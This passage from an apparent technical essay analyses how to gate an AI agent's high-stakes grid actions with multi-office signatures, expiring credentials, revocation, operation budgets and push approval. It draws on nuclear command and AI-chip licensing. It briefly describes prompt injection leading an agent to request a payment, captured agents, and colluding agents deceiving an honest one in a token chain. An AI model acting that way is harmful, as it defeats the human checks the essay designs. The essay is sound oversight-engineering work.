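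Whether officials should see each other's decisions is a harder question. A dishonest coordinator could give the ministry and the judge different accounts while every signature stays valid, so the draft recommends showing each approver what earlier ones decided. But a judge who sees that the ministry and the control room have already signed may trust them instead of checking for herself. The operator could show every office the same facts from one signed record and reveal earlier decisions only after the office has formed its own view.

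### Choosing which offices must agree

A three-of-five rule treats the offices as interchangeable, although the minister may appoint the regulator and give orders to the control room. The minister, regulator and control room could satisfy the rule without the judge or the parliamentary officer knowing. The rule could instead require one approval from each branch of government, given by the judge, the parliamentary officer and any one of the three executive offices.

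If all five offices were independent, the branch rule would not be worth adopting. It would reduce the capture risk only from 0.008% to 0.002%, and would raise blocked orders from 0.12% to 9.8%, because nobody could replace an absent judge. But if there is a 5% chance that the minister controls all three executive offices at once, the capture risk rises to 5% under the three-of-five rule and only 0.004% under the branch rule. The authority cut is three under both rules, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

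Deputies solve most of the availability problem. If either of two judges and either of two parliamentary officers can sign, the branch rule blocks 0.5% of genuine orders, and the capture risk is about 0.02%. Each deputy raises the risk by adding another person to threaten or deceive, but it stays about 300 times lower than under the plain count.

Separate signatures let the gate enforce a branch rule directly, while threshold signing would need a separate key for each branch. EP-QUORUM handles branch rules poorly for now. Its signature-counting mode accepts any eligible approvers, whatever their roles. In its ordered mode, the policy names one approver for each position and allows no substitute, so if three named officials are each unreachable 5% of the time, the policy blocks 14% of orders.

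The US Air Force uses a structured rule for launching its Minuteman III nuclear missiles. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese from an Air Force public-affairs office, describes two requirements that correspond to the two ways an authorization check can fail. Positive control means being able to launch when the president orders it, whatever goes wrong. Nuclear surety means preventing any launch the president has not ordered.

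Two officers staff each missile launch control center. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, they must turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both. Together they produce one launch vote. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* explains that the launch begins only when a second vote arrives from another launch control center or an airborne command center.

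One captured crew can't start a launch, and it can't stop an authorized one because several other centers can override it. Any rule that requires t of n authorities to agree has the same two properties as long as t is at least two and less than n. Pairing officers in each center adds a safeguard that vote counting doesn't, because each officer can see what the other does. The Air Force also screens its staff for people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

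These accounts describe the design but do not report how crews perform in tests. The design also protects against a narrower danger than the one Davidson and colleagues describe. The crews confirm that an order is genuine but don't decide whether it is wise or lawful, so requiring two votes stops a rogue crew but does not limit the president's authority. For the grid, five signatures from control-room staff who must obey the minister would likewise confirm only that the minister gave the order. At least some of the offices that sign need the right to refuse.

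### When two groups sign opposite orders

Under the three-of-five rule, two conflicting orders, such as "disconnect the east" and "keep the east connected", can both pass only if at least one office signs both, because any two groups of three share at least one member. An attacker who has captured the ministry can add its signature to "disconnect" alongside those of the judge and the regulator, and to "keep connected" alongside those of the control room and the parliamentary officer. Both orders then have three valid signatures.

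A single gate that received two conflicting orders could detect the contradiction and hold off on acting. But two substations cut off from each other by a storm might receive one order each. One would open its breakers while the other kept supplying power, possibly through lines that can't carry the extra load.

To rule this out, any two groups large enough to approve an order must share at least one honest office. Two groups of t offices out of n share at least 2t − n. If f offices are dishonest, the overlap has to be larger than f:

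2t − n ≥ f + 1.

The operator could satisfy this by requiring everyone to sign, but then a single dishonest office could block every order by staying silent. Genuine orders must still pass when all f dishonest offices refuse, so t can be at most n − f. Putting the largest allowed value of t into the inequality gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Tolerating one dishonest office takes at least four offices, and tolerating two takes at least seven. The table uses the same 5% and 2% as before and assumes independence.

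| Rule | Dishonest offices it tolerates without a contradiction or a block | Genuine orders blocked by absences | Attacker controls enough offices for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.003% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.00008% |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 0.000007% |

Under a three-of-five rule, two captured offices can't forge an order, but one is enough to produce contradictory orders. If contradictory orders are a serious danger, requiring five signatures from seven offices is better than requiring four from five on every measure in the table, but it means finding two more offices that are really independent.

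The guarantee also assumes that honest offices never sign both orders, but an honest judge may sign a disconnection at 18:41 and have good reason to cancel it at 18:43. The records therefore need sequence numbers. A cancellation would name the order it replaces and carry the next number, and each office's signing device would refuse to sign two different orders with the same number. A gate that has both records would obey the one with the higher number, but a gate that never receives the cancellation will still act on the original order, as in the partition example.

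The operator could make cancelling easier than ordering, for example by letting any two offices cancel a disconnection that has not started. Absences would then almost never prevent a cancellation, because four of the five offices would have to be unreachable. An attacker who held two offices could cancel a genuine order, and the probability of an attacker holding two is 0.38% with the figures above. Even if every office is honest, two could cancel an order that the other three approved, so the gate needs a fixed rule that a valid cancellation overrides a valid approval.

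This shortcut should end when the breakers open. After that, "stop" means reconnecting the region. That could bring back the overload, so it should need the same three signatures as the disconnection.

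## How can a stored permission with an expiry time stand in for a live check?

Counting signatures during an emergency works only if enough officials can sign at the time, but they could also sign beforehand. In October, the five offices could approve a class of actions, such as disconnecting any one region for up to two hours when the meters show an overload. The gate could store that approval, called a credential, and use it during winter storms. The credential works even when every line to the offices is down, but if the offices change their minds during the outage, the gate can't find out, as in the partition argument. The expiry time limits how long the gate can keep using an approval the offices no longer support.

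### What the gate can check alone

A credential for the grid would have most of the same fields as a single approval, but a later expiry time. It should also contain the agent's public key, so that someone who copies the credential can't use it without the matching private key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes short-lived access tokens for AI agents, each tied to the agent's key in this way.

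To disconnect the east, the agent signs a request and sends it with the credential. The gate checks the offices' signatures, the scope and the time as it would for a single approval. It also checks the agent's signature against the key in the credential and looks up how many times the agent has already used the credential. The gate can do all of this without a connection.

### Choosing the lifetime

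Let L be the lifetime of a credential and R the time between renewals. Suppose credentials last 24 hours and the gate fetches a new one every 6 hours. If the link fails just after a renewal, the gate can work for another 24 hours. In the worst case the link fails just before a renewal, when the credential is already 6 hours old and has 18 hours left. So the gate is sure to get through any outage shorter than

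L − R = 24 − 6 = 18 hours,

provided it renews as soon as the link returns.

In the worst case, a revoked permission can stay usable for as long as L. If the offices withdraw the permission a minute after a renewal and the link then fails, the gate will accept the old credential for almost 24 more hours. While the link works, the issuer can refuse the next renewal, and a well-built gate would then discard the old credential, which limits exposure to 6 hours. But an attacker who controls the line can block the refusal, so a cautious designer plans for 24 hours of exposure.

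| Lifetime (L) | Renewal (R) | Outage the gate is sure to survive | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 78 hours | 6 hours | 72 hours | 78 hours |

Renewing more often lets the gate keep working through a longer outage without adding to the exposure, but the outage it is sure to survive, L − R, is always shorter than the maximum exposure, L. A grid operator who wants to be sure the gate will last through a three-day storm has to accept that a revoked permission might keep working for more than three days.

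Officials who sign four times a day all winter will start doing it by reflex. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining a stable identity record for each agent with short-lived, narrow permissions. In the grid, the offices could sign one policy for the season and let a server issue daily credentials under it. If the gate also checks the offices' signatures on the policy, an attacker who captures the server can't issue broader permissions than the policy allows. But the attacker could keep renewing a permission that the offices had withdrawn, so the policy needs an expiry date too.

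### Why fast agents change the calculation

A day of exposure is only as bad as what the agent can do in a day. If an agent performs v operations per unit of time, a revoked credential allows up to

v × L

operations. A person who makes one request a second can make 60 in a minute, while software running at 10,000 requests a second can make 600,000. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, uses these figures to argue that expiry times designed for people don't suit agents. He is an engineer at Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access. His alternative is a credential that expires after a fixed number of operations, which South also recommends for fast agents.

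Parakhin simulated an agent that updates sales records at 100 operations per tick, the simulator's unit of time. The authority revoked the agent's permission at the start. A credential that lasted 60 ticks allowed 6,000 unauthorized operations. Checking with the authority every 23 ticks allowed 2,400, and pushing the revocation to the agent with a 5-tick delay allowed 500. A budget of 50 operations limited the unauthorized operations to 50.

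These numbers follow from the inputs. The simulator multiplied 100 operations per tick by 60 ticks, and all ten runs gave identical results, as Parakhin acknowledges a fixed schedule must. The 120-fold gap also depends on the settings he compared, since a credential lasting half a tick would have allowed 50 operations too.

His other two scenarios show more clearly how the results depend on the settings chosen. With ten slower agents at a bank, a budget of 60 operations allowed 32.3 unauthorized operations on average, slightly more than the 29.9 that a 120-tick credential allowed. In the third scenario, the budget allowed 16.0 and the time limit allowed 2,950.8. But that credential lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so the credential could not expire during the run.

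Still, the budget has the advantage that a faster agent can't exceed it. Parakhin measures its overhead as the share of operations that require contact with the authority, which is 2% for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of 10. These percentages hold only if the authority responds. He mentions outages only to point out that a cut-off agent can't exceed its budget, and doesn't discuss the work it can't do. In an outage, the agent in his sales example would use up 50 operations in half a tick and stop, whereas one with a 60-tick credential might continue for most of the 60 ticks.

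A budget therefore has the same trade-off. An agent that must keep working at rate v through an outage of length T needs vT operations left in its budget, and an attacker who captures the agent can use all of them. If the agent fetches a new budget of n whenever m operations remain, it is guaranteed only m operations during an outage, but an attacker could use up to n. Here m corresponds to L − R and n to L.

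Budgets help most when legitimate work is much slower than the agent's top speed. Suppose the grid agent normally sends 200 switching commands a day but could send ten a minute. A captured agent could send 14,400 commands on a revoked 24-hour credential. If the credential also limits it to 200, legitimate work continues as before and the number of commands a captured agent could send falls by a factor of 72. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes licences with both a budget and a time window. People sign these licences slowly online, and a device then enforces them offline.

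Parakhin concedes that an attacker could use the budget on the most harmful operations available. Counting those operations separately would be sensible, so that a credential might allow a thousand small battery adjustments but only one regional disconnection. Gates that don't share a record would each keep their own count, so each credential should name a single gate.

### Heartbeats and pushed revocation

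A heartbeat is a short signed message that an authority sends at regular intervals to confirm that a permission still stands. If the messages stop, the agent stops too. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that credentials renewed this way limit how long an agent's authority outlives a lost controller. As with any expiring credential, the time limit also determines how long a break in communication the agent can survive. If the offices send a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the gate blocks the agent after 30 seconds of silence, an agent whose permission has been withdrawn can keep acting for up to 30 seconds, but the agent is only sure to survive a break of up to 20 seconds. Anyone who can jam the line for 30 seconds can stop it. Like an approval, each heartbeat needs a fresh number or time to prevent reuse.

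With pushed revocation, the authority sends a message when it withdraws a permission. This works quickly while the link is up but has no effect while the link is down. If the authority waits for every gate to reply, one offline gate can hold up the whole process.

A relay server can acknowledge a revocation that never reaches the gates meant to enforce it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gates on Amazon's cloud, with two relays that each passed revocations to four gates. They then blocked the path from one relay to its gates. That relay still stored and acknowledged the revocation, so it looked complete to the sender, but its four gates let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The same thing happened in each of 30 rounds, and again when they rebuilt the whole system.

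The way they divided the calls fixed the number at 112, so the experiment doesn't measure how often relays fail in practice. In a more realistic test, an AI agent chose its own next steps while working on file and database tasks. After a revocation reached the relays but not all the gates, the gates allowed 344 of the agent's calls, 145 of which changed something. When the revocation reached every gate, the gates refused all 31 later calls. An authority should therefore treat a revocation as complete only when every gate has confirmed that it is blocking the agent. Before then, it should assume that the permission will keep working until it expires.

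| Method | Longest exposure | What the agent can still do in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime L, renewed every R | L | Work for at least L − R |
| Budget of n operations, renewed when m remain | n operations, at any speed | At least m operations |
| Heartbeat every h, block after silence s | s | Work for at least s − h |
| Pushed revocation, no expiry | The delivery time, or the whole outage if the link is down | Everything |

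A designer can use several of these at once. For the grid, pushed revocation would work on ordinary days, and an expiry time and a budget would limit the damage when a revocation doesn't arrive.

Withdrawing a permission also may not cancel its legal effects. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorized stays bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing of the revocation. A supplier who accepts an order after the revocation but before the stored permission expires could still demand payment.

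### Revocation, ticks and clocks

Well before AI agents existed, computer scientists had proved that stored permissions and revocation are hard to combine. *On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control* (Chaudhuri, 2008) compares two designs for a file system. In the simple one, a single server holds both the files and the access list and checks the list at every use. In the distributed one, an access server gives users capabilities, which are unforgeable permissions, and a separate storage server accepts them. Chaudhuri calls the distributed design safe if it never allows anything the simple one would forbid.

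A stored permission, or capability, can safely replace a live check if nobody ever loses access. If an administrator can revoke access, the replacement is unsafe because a user can collect a capability, lose the right to the file, and then use the capability. Chaudhuri restored safety by giving both servers a shared clock. Every capability expires at the next tick, and changes to the access list take effect only at ticks. He called this a "midnight-shift scheme", after the way a museum or bank changes its guards.

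Part of this gain comes from a weaker guarantee. Chaudhuri changed the simple design too, so both designs delay revocations until the next tick. If a tick is a day, a permission withdrawn at nine in the morning works until midnight without violating either design's rules. The scheme also handles outages badly, because a new capability isn't available until the tick when the old one expires. If a storm cuts the line across midnight, the gate has no valid capability.

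The gate checks expiry times against its clock, so an attacker who sets the clock back a day can make yesterday's credential work again, and one who sets it forward can make every genuine credential look expired. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as proof that a permission has ended only if the time comes from an authenticated source with a stated limit on its error. If the clock may be wrong by up to e, the gate is sure to survive an outage of only L − R − e, and exposure can last up to L + e.

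Ordinary clock drift hardly matters, because a quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses less than two seconds a day. Resets are more dangerous, because a gate that loses power may restart with a date from years ago. The gate needs a battery-powered clock that its software can't turn back. Storing the latest time it has seen in any signed message, and never setting its clock earlier than that, isn't enough. An attacker could cut the link and keep restarting the gate, which would return the clock to the stored time each time, and the credential might never expire.

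Some systems handle revocation without clocks. Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein (2026), in *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control*, specify rules for group chats and shared documents in which every device keeps its own copy of the group's log and acts without a live check. Each entry includes hashes of the entries its author had already seen, which shows that those entries came first. If somebody used a permission without having seen its revocation, the devices cancel that use when they combine their logs. An attacker who pretends not to have seen the revocation gains nothing, because the devices cancel that use too. The software that the researchers have verified so far covers only simplified versions of these rules. The approach suits reversible actions such as renaming a group, but it can't undo a blackout.

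### When agents pass permissions on

The grid agent might give part of its job to other agents, such as one that controls a bank of batteries. It should pass on only the part of its permission that the battery agent needs. OAuth is the most widely used system for granting software access to online services, but *AIP* (2026) points out that only the server that issued an OAuth permission can narrow it. During an outage, the agent would therefore have to pass on all of its permission or none of it.

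Macaroons, a kind of token that came out in 2014, solve this with a chain of codes. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short value that nobody can compute without a particular key. The issuer, which has a secret key k, computes the first code, and each holder can add restrictions:

tag₀ = MAC(k, name of the permission)

tag₁ = MAC(tag₀, "battery bank 3 only")

tag₂ = MAC(tag₁, "before 19:00")

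The grid agent receives tag₀, adds the restriction to battery bank 3, and passes on the text with tag₁. The battery agent can add the time limit but can't remove the battery bank restriction, because nobody can compute tag₀ from tag₁. The gate holds k, so it can recompute the chain and check that the final tag matches.

This means every gate that can check a macaroon can also make an unrestricted one, so an attacker who captures a gate can forge permissions for all the others that share its key. *AIP* therefore recommends macaroons only where a single organization trusts everything that checks them. Biscuits, a newer kind of token, use public-key signatures instead, so a gate needs only a public key, which can't be used to make permissions. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes biscuits as a sequence of signed blocks containing facts and rules that a gate can evaluate by itself.

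*CAPMAS* (2026) describes a weakness in macaroons that affects agents in the middle of a chain. These agents can read the restrictions in plain text but can't verify them without k, so two dishonest agents on either side of an honest one could trick it into adding a restriction that it would not normally allow. *CAPMAS* calls this a highly specific attack. An independent service could confirm the token's contents before an agent passes it on, but that requires a connection, and the main reason for using macaroons is to work without one.

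Revoking a chain of permissions is harder than creating one. The issuer may never learn that the battery agent exists, because the grid agent narrowed the permission offline. South describes revocation down such a chain as largely unsolved. The simplest protection is to prevent holders from passing on more time than they have. *Agent Authenticator* requires each permission in a chain to be a subset of the one above it in services, actions and expiry, so if the original lasts 24 hours, the whole chain expires with it. If each holder could issue a fresh 24-hour permission, a chain of four could last almost four days.

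Cancelling one link early is complicated when an agent has more than one source of authority. Suppose the battery agent takes instructions from both the grid agent and a maintenance agent, and the offices withdraw only its link to the grid agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, argue that the battery agent should keep the permissions it holds through the maintenance agent. Under their rule, an agent loses its authority only if every path to it from a trusted source ran through the withdrawn link.

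Simpler rules stop too many agents or too few. Software that cancels everything below the withdrawn link stops agents that still have valid authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang found 320 cases where this would have happened in 500 recorded runs of multi-agent workflows. Software that cancels only what one organization can see might leave a contractor's agent running after its authority has gone. Software that judges simultaneous withdrawals separately would leave the battery agent running after it lost both links, because the agent is allowed to continue after losing either one alone.

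Their rule assumes that any single source of authority is enough, so it doesn't cover a permission that needs approval from three offices, as a regional disconnection does. They also don't address how a revocation reaches the gates.

A command sent under a permission can also take effect after the permission ends. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has already put a message in another service's queue. The controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's program close, but the other service still acts on the message. In their small simulation, which used no real outside services, the late command went through in the runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the permission, and failed when the service checked again at the moment of acting. The same applies to expiry. If the grid agent queues a command at 23:59 on a credential that ends at midnight, the breakers have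 to check the time when they open, or the command could still run after the credential expires.

### Web certificates

The web has used expiring credentials for decades. A company called a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a certain website, and a visitor's browser checks the signature without contacting the authority. If a thief steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate. Authorities first published lists of revoked certificates and later ran servers that browsers could query about a single certificate.

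These servers sometimes failed to answer. Most browsers failed open and loaded the page anyway, because failing closed would have let one broken server block every site that depended on it. But a thief who wants to impersonate a site usually needs control of the victim's network connection, which also lets him block the query, so the check failed in the attacks it was meant to stop. Google's Chrome stopped making these queries for most certificates in 2012. Mozilla's Firefox now uses CRLite, which sends browsers a compressed list of revoked certificates in advance, so they don't need to query a server during the visit.

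The other response was to shorten certificate lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules, voted in April 2025 to reduce the maximum in steps. The limit was 398 days until March 2026 and is now 200. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. Certificates that last a week or less don't need a means of revocation.

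A site that renews a 47-day certificate every 30 days can survive a 17-day failure of its certificate authority, but a thief could use a stolen key for up to 47 days. That may be acceptable for most websites, but the grid would need lifetimes of hours or days, because a 47-day permission could leave an agent able to black out a region for up to 47 days after the offices withdrew it.

### Expiring licences for AI chips

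Some proposals would apply the same idea to the hardware that AI runs on. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers get around the rules. A smuggler would have reason to block any message that could disable a chip. A chip with an expiring licence would instead stop if it were cut off, because it needs a new licence to keep running. A regulator could then halt it by not renewing the licence.

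*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design that a manufacturer could add by updating the chip's firmware, its built-in software. The regulator signs each licence, which specifies one chip, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a modern AI chip, that allowance would last just under seven days of continuous use.

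When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with a valid signature, the chip's own device number, a sensible allowance, and a licence number higher than any it has used before. It records that number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. This operation budget doesn't need a reliable source of the date, because the chip counts its own cycles.

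A licence without an expiry date stays valid until it is used, however, so owners could stockpile licences and keep working after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that chips prove they have used their old licences before the regulator sends more, but he also wants each chip to store several so that honest owners aren't interrupted. With two week-long licences in reserve, a chip could work through about two weeks of trouble at the regulator, but it would also keep running for two weeks or more after the regulator decided to halt it.

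In the simplest version, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, because storing the meter reading safely would need memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie thinks chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of that kind for recording used licences. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 bits would need licences lasting at least two and a half weeks to run for five years, and longer licences increase exposure.

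*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires, which would make a false refusal less disruptive. The licences also make the regulator's signing key extremely valuable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists licence forgery as a key risk. To deal with a stolen key, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators.

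Petrie thought in 2024 that chips with common security features could support his design within a year, though he warned that an owner could still attack the hardware physically. Building the mechanism into the chip would be more secure but take longer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks through a chip so that an attacker can't easily disable them all, but notes that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that rated such mechanisms at "low technological readiness" and noted that no working prototypes existed.

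US lawmakers are considering a less drastic measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, under which periodic inspections could be enough. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that in early December the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

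A chip licence would be a very coarse check on orders to an AI system. A chip can count cycles but can't detect whether the grid agent is balancing supply or blacking out a city, so a regulator who let the licence lapse would stop both.

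## When do extra communication channels help, and when do they weaken the check?

If a storm keeps the fibre line down until after the gate's stored credential expires, the gate needs another way to receive messages from the offices. The operator could install other routes in advance, such as a radio link and a satellite terminal. Whether they make the grid safer depends on how the gate verifies that a message is genuine.

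### Signed orders and trusted lines

The gate in the grid example checks signatures, so an approval can arrive by any route, even on a memory stick carried by a courier. An attacker who takes over the satellite terminal can only block approvals, so the extra route doesn't make it easier to black out a region.

Many organizations trust an order because of the channel it came through. A control room might obey any instruction that comes over a private telephone line from the ministry, because nobody else is supposed to have access to that line. Anyone who gets onto the line can then give orders. If the control room also obeys instructions by radio and email, an attacker can pick whichever is easiest to break into.

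Suppose there are k channels. Each is down with probability p, an attacker controls each with probability q, and all of these events are independent. If the gate accepts an unsigned order from any one channel, then

chance that no channel can carry a genuine order = pᵏ

chance that an attacker can forge an order = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If the gate acts only when the same order arrives over every channel, the trade reverses:

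chance that a genuine order fails = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that an attacker can forge an order = qᵏ.

The table uses p = 5% and q = 2%.

| What the gate accepts | Genuine order can't get through | Attacker can forge an order |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned order, only one channel exists | 5% | 2% |
| Unsigned order from any one of three | 0.0125% | 5.9% |
| Unsigned order from any two of three | 0.73% | 0.12% |
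| Unsigned order from all three | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| Signed order from any one of three | 0.0125% | Depends on the signing keys, not the channels |

Accepting an unsigned order from any of three channels makes outages 400 times rarer than with a single channel, but nearly triples the chance of forgery. Requiring the order to arrive on two of the three makes both outages and forgery less likely than with a single channel, so it is a reasonable choice for equipment too old to check signatures. Signing orders gives the lowest outage rate without adding any risk of forgery.

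The outage figures apply only if an attacker who controls a channel lets genuine orders through. If the attacker discards them, each channel fails 6.9% of the time and all three fail together 0.033% of the time, so three channels are still far more reliable than one.

Extra routes also help with revocation. An attacker who wants the gate to keep accepting a withdrawn permission has to stop the signed revocation from arriving. If the offices send every revocation by every route, he has to cut all the routes to do that.

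A signature protects an order only once someone signs it. The judge first has to learn about the overload, and whatever channel brings her the facts is a trusted line in the sense above. The Bybit employees' signatures were genuine, but they were relying on a falsified web page to see what they were signing. The "all channels" rule helps here because, if the judge signs only when the control room's report matches a meter reading she receives separately, an attacker has to falsify both.

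### How US nuclear orders reach the crews

The US military sends nuclear launch orders by many routes, and crews check codes inside the message. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists secure phone lines, undersea cables, command aircraft and satellites among the links.

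In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) describes how the president chooses a response and officers in the Pentagon's war room challenge him to prove his identity with a set of codes. The officers then send an order about half as long as a tweet directly to the submarines, bombers and missile crews. It contains the launch time, the chosen plan, codes that unlock the weapons and codes that authenticate the order. The crews check the authentication codes against codes they already hold. According to the National Park Service, the two officers in a Minuteman control center opened the safe containing their launch keys only after this check.

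Because the codes travel with the order, the crews don't have to trust the sender's radio, and the military can have several backup senders. If an attack destroyed the war room, Blair expects Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska would take over, though the military also has an alternate center and an airborne one. The War Zone's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes* describes a Cold War rocket that could broadcast a launch order from the edge of space for up to 30 minutes. Crews couldn't have telephoned the rocket to confirm the order, so they would have had to rely on the codes alone.

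The government keeps secret how hard the codes are to forge. The public copy of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's partly declassified emergency procedures (1979) omits the chapter on authentication. A code is also weaker than a digital signature if the sender and the crew hold the same secret, because a thief could forge orders with the crew's copy, as with a macaroon.

Extra senders also add risk, because any backup that can send a real order can send one by accident, and crews would have no reason to reject it if it carried valid codes. Blair writes that he personally knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He gives no date or details, so it is hard to tell how close the mistake came to causing harm. To guard against similar mistakes, the grid's operator should put the word "exercise" in the signed record of every drill,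 where no relay can drop it unnoticed.

The number of channels available on an ordinary day can also overstate how many will work in an emergency. *The Navy's Strategic Communications Systems* (1979), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, used the Navy's own evaluations to find that in peacetime the Navy could reach its missile submarines almost 100% of the time through a combination of systems. In a nuclear war, the Navy expected only one of these links to survive, a small fleet of relay aircraft. The k in the formulas should count only the channels that would still work during the emergency the designer has in mind.

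Some weapons would attack many links at once. Secret US studies had concluded that high-altitude nuclear explosions, and the electromagnetic pulses they cause, could paralyze communications despite the countermeasures already in place, according to the National Security Archive's summary of a declassified history of US strategic communications up to 1981, prepared for the Joint Chiefs. Laying more cables of the same kind would not have helped much. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* distinguishes path redundancy (having several routes) from path diversity (having routes of different kinds). If the grid's operator laid three fibre cables in the same trench, it would have redundancy without diversity. Today's nuclear system has both, though Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question how much of it would survive.

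In October 2010, a control center in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Air Force Global Strike Command says an aircraft can also launch Minuteman missiles, so a fault in one center doesn't necessarily prevent their launch.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. This measures false refusals, so a high score would be reassuring about genuine orders. Measuring how often crews might accept an invalid order would require a separate test with bad codes.

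### Checking by telephone

If the judge has lost her signing device and telephones the control room to approve the disconnection, recognizing her voice is weak evidence that she is the caller. Software can now imitate a person's voice from recordings, and recordings of a judge are easy to find.

When a caller claims to be an authorized person, the usual defence is for the control room to hang up and dial the number it has on file for her. This stops an attacker who can imitate her voice well but doesn't control her phone line. It fails if he has persuaded the phone company to redirect her number, changed the control room's directory or stolen her phone. It gives no protection if the control room dials a number that the caller supplied.

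Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cloned voice fools the control room in 50% of attempts and the attacker controls the judge's phone line in 2%. Requiring a call-back to the judge cuts the success rate of false orders from 50% to 1%, because the attacker then needs both the voice and the line. Even a perfect imitation would raise this only to 2%. The call-back therefore stays effective as cloned voices improve, but it makes the control room depend on the phone network and the directory, and the 2% figure depends on how secure those are.

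The judge could also give a code word agreed in advance. This shows the speaker knows the word but doesn't tie the word to a particular order. An attacker who tricked her into saying it on another call could use it to approve something else, so she would need a new word for each order and would have to read the details back.

### Push approval for AI agents

Software can replace the voice with a prompt on the official's phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify a widely known way to do this, usually called CIBA. Their first example is a call-center worker who needs to know whether a caller is the real customer. When the software that needs approval is an AI agent, it works like this:

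1. The agent proves its own identity to an identity provider, a service that manages logins, and sends a request naming the person whose approval it needs.
2. The provider replies at once with a long random number that identifies the request, and a time limit. The limit in the specification's sample reply is 120 seconds.
3. The provider contacts the person on a separate device, usually a phone. The person logs in there and approves or refuses.
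4. If the person approves, the agent receives a token, which is a credential it can present to other services. It can collect the token by asking the provider repeatedly or after the provider notifies it, or the provider can send the token directly.

*Asynchronous Authorization*, documentation from the login software vendor Auth0, describes using a separate phone to get consent when agents working in the background reach sensitive steps, such as buying a flight. This helps against prompt injection because a malicious web page might get the agent to request a payment, but the agent can't approve it on a phone it doesn't control.

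One of CIBA's safeguards works less well when nobody is watching the agent. Fernandez and colleagues let the software show a short code on both its own screen and the person's phone, so that the person can see that both belong to the same request. This works at a petrol pump, where the customer is looking at both screens. Slides for *Out of Band, Just in time Auth for MCP* (MCP Dev Summit, 2026) describe an agent that seeks a flight upgrade in the background until a request appears on the owner's phone, where the owner has no second screen to compare it with.

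The other safeguard is a secret code that the person must supply before any prompt can reach the phone, which stops strangers from sending unwanted prompts. But the software isn't allowed to store the code and must ask for it each time, so an agent that works while its owner sleeps can't use this safeguard. Without it, somebody who takes over the agent can keep sending prompts until a tired official accepts one.

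The phone therefore has to show the action itself. Auth0 has combined CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests, a standard for describing the requested action in structured fields. For the grid, these would be the region, start time and duration. The judge could then read what she was approving, but the gate would still need to compare the same fields with the action the agent later takes.

A plain CIBA approval also differs from the signed approvals in the grid example because the provider issues the token and the official signs nothing. If all five offices approved through the same provider, an attacker who controlled it could issue five approvals without contacting anyone, so the authority cut would be one. It would be safer if each phone signed the order with its office's own key and the provider only delivered the prompt. An attacker who controlled the provider could then withhold requests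 but couldn't forge approvals.

Push approval does little for availability because the agent's link to the provider, the provider itself and its link to the phone must all work. If each is down 5% of the time, a request fails 14.3% of the time, the same as in the table's "all three" row. Push approval therefore works well for reaching officials on a normal day but poorly in a storm. Developers also have not yet agreed on how to build it into agents. The summit's slides leave open whether it should become part of MCP, the protocol that many agents use to connect to tools.

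### Falling back to a weaker channel

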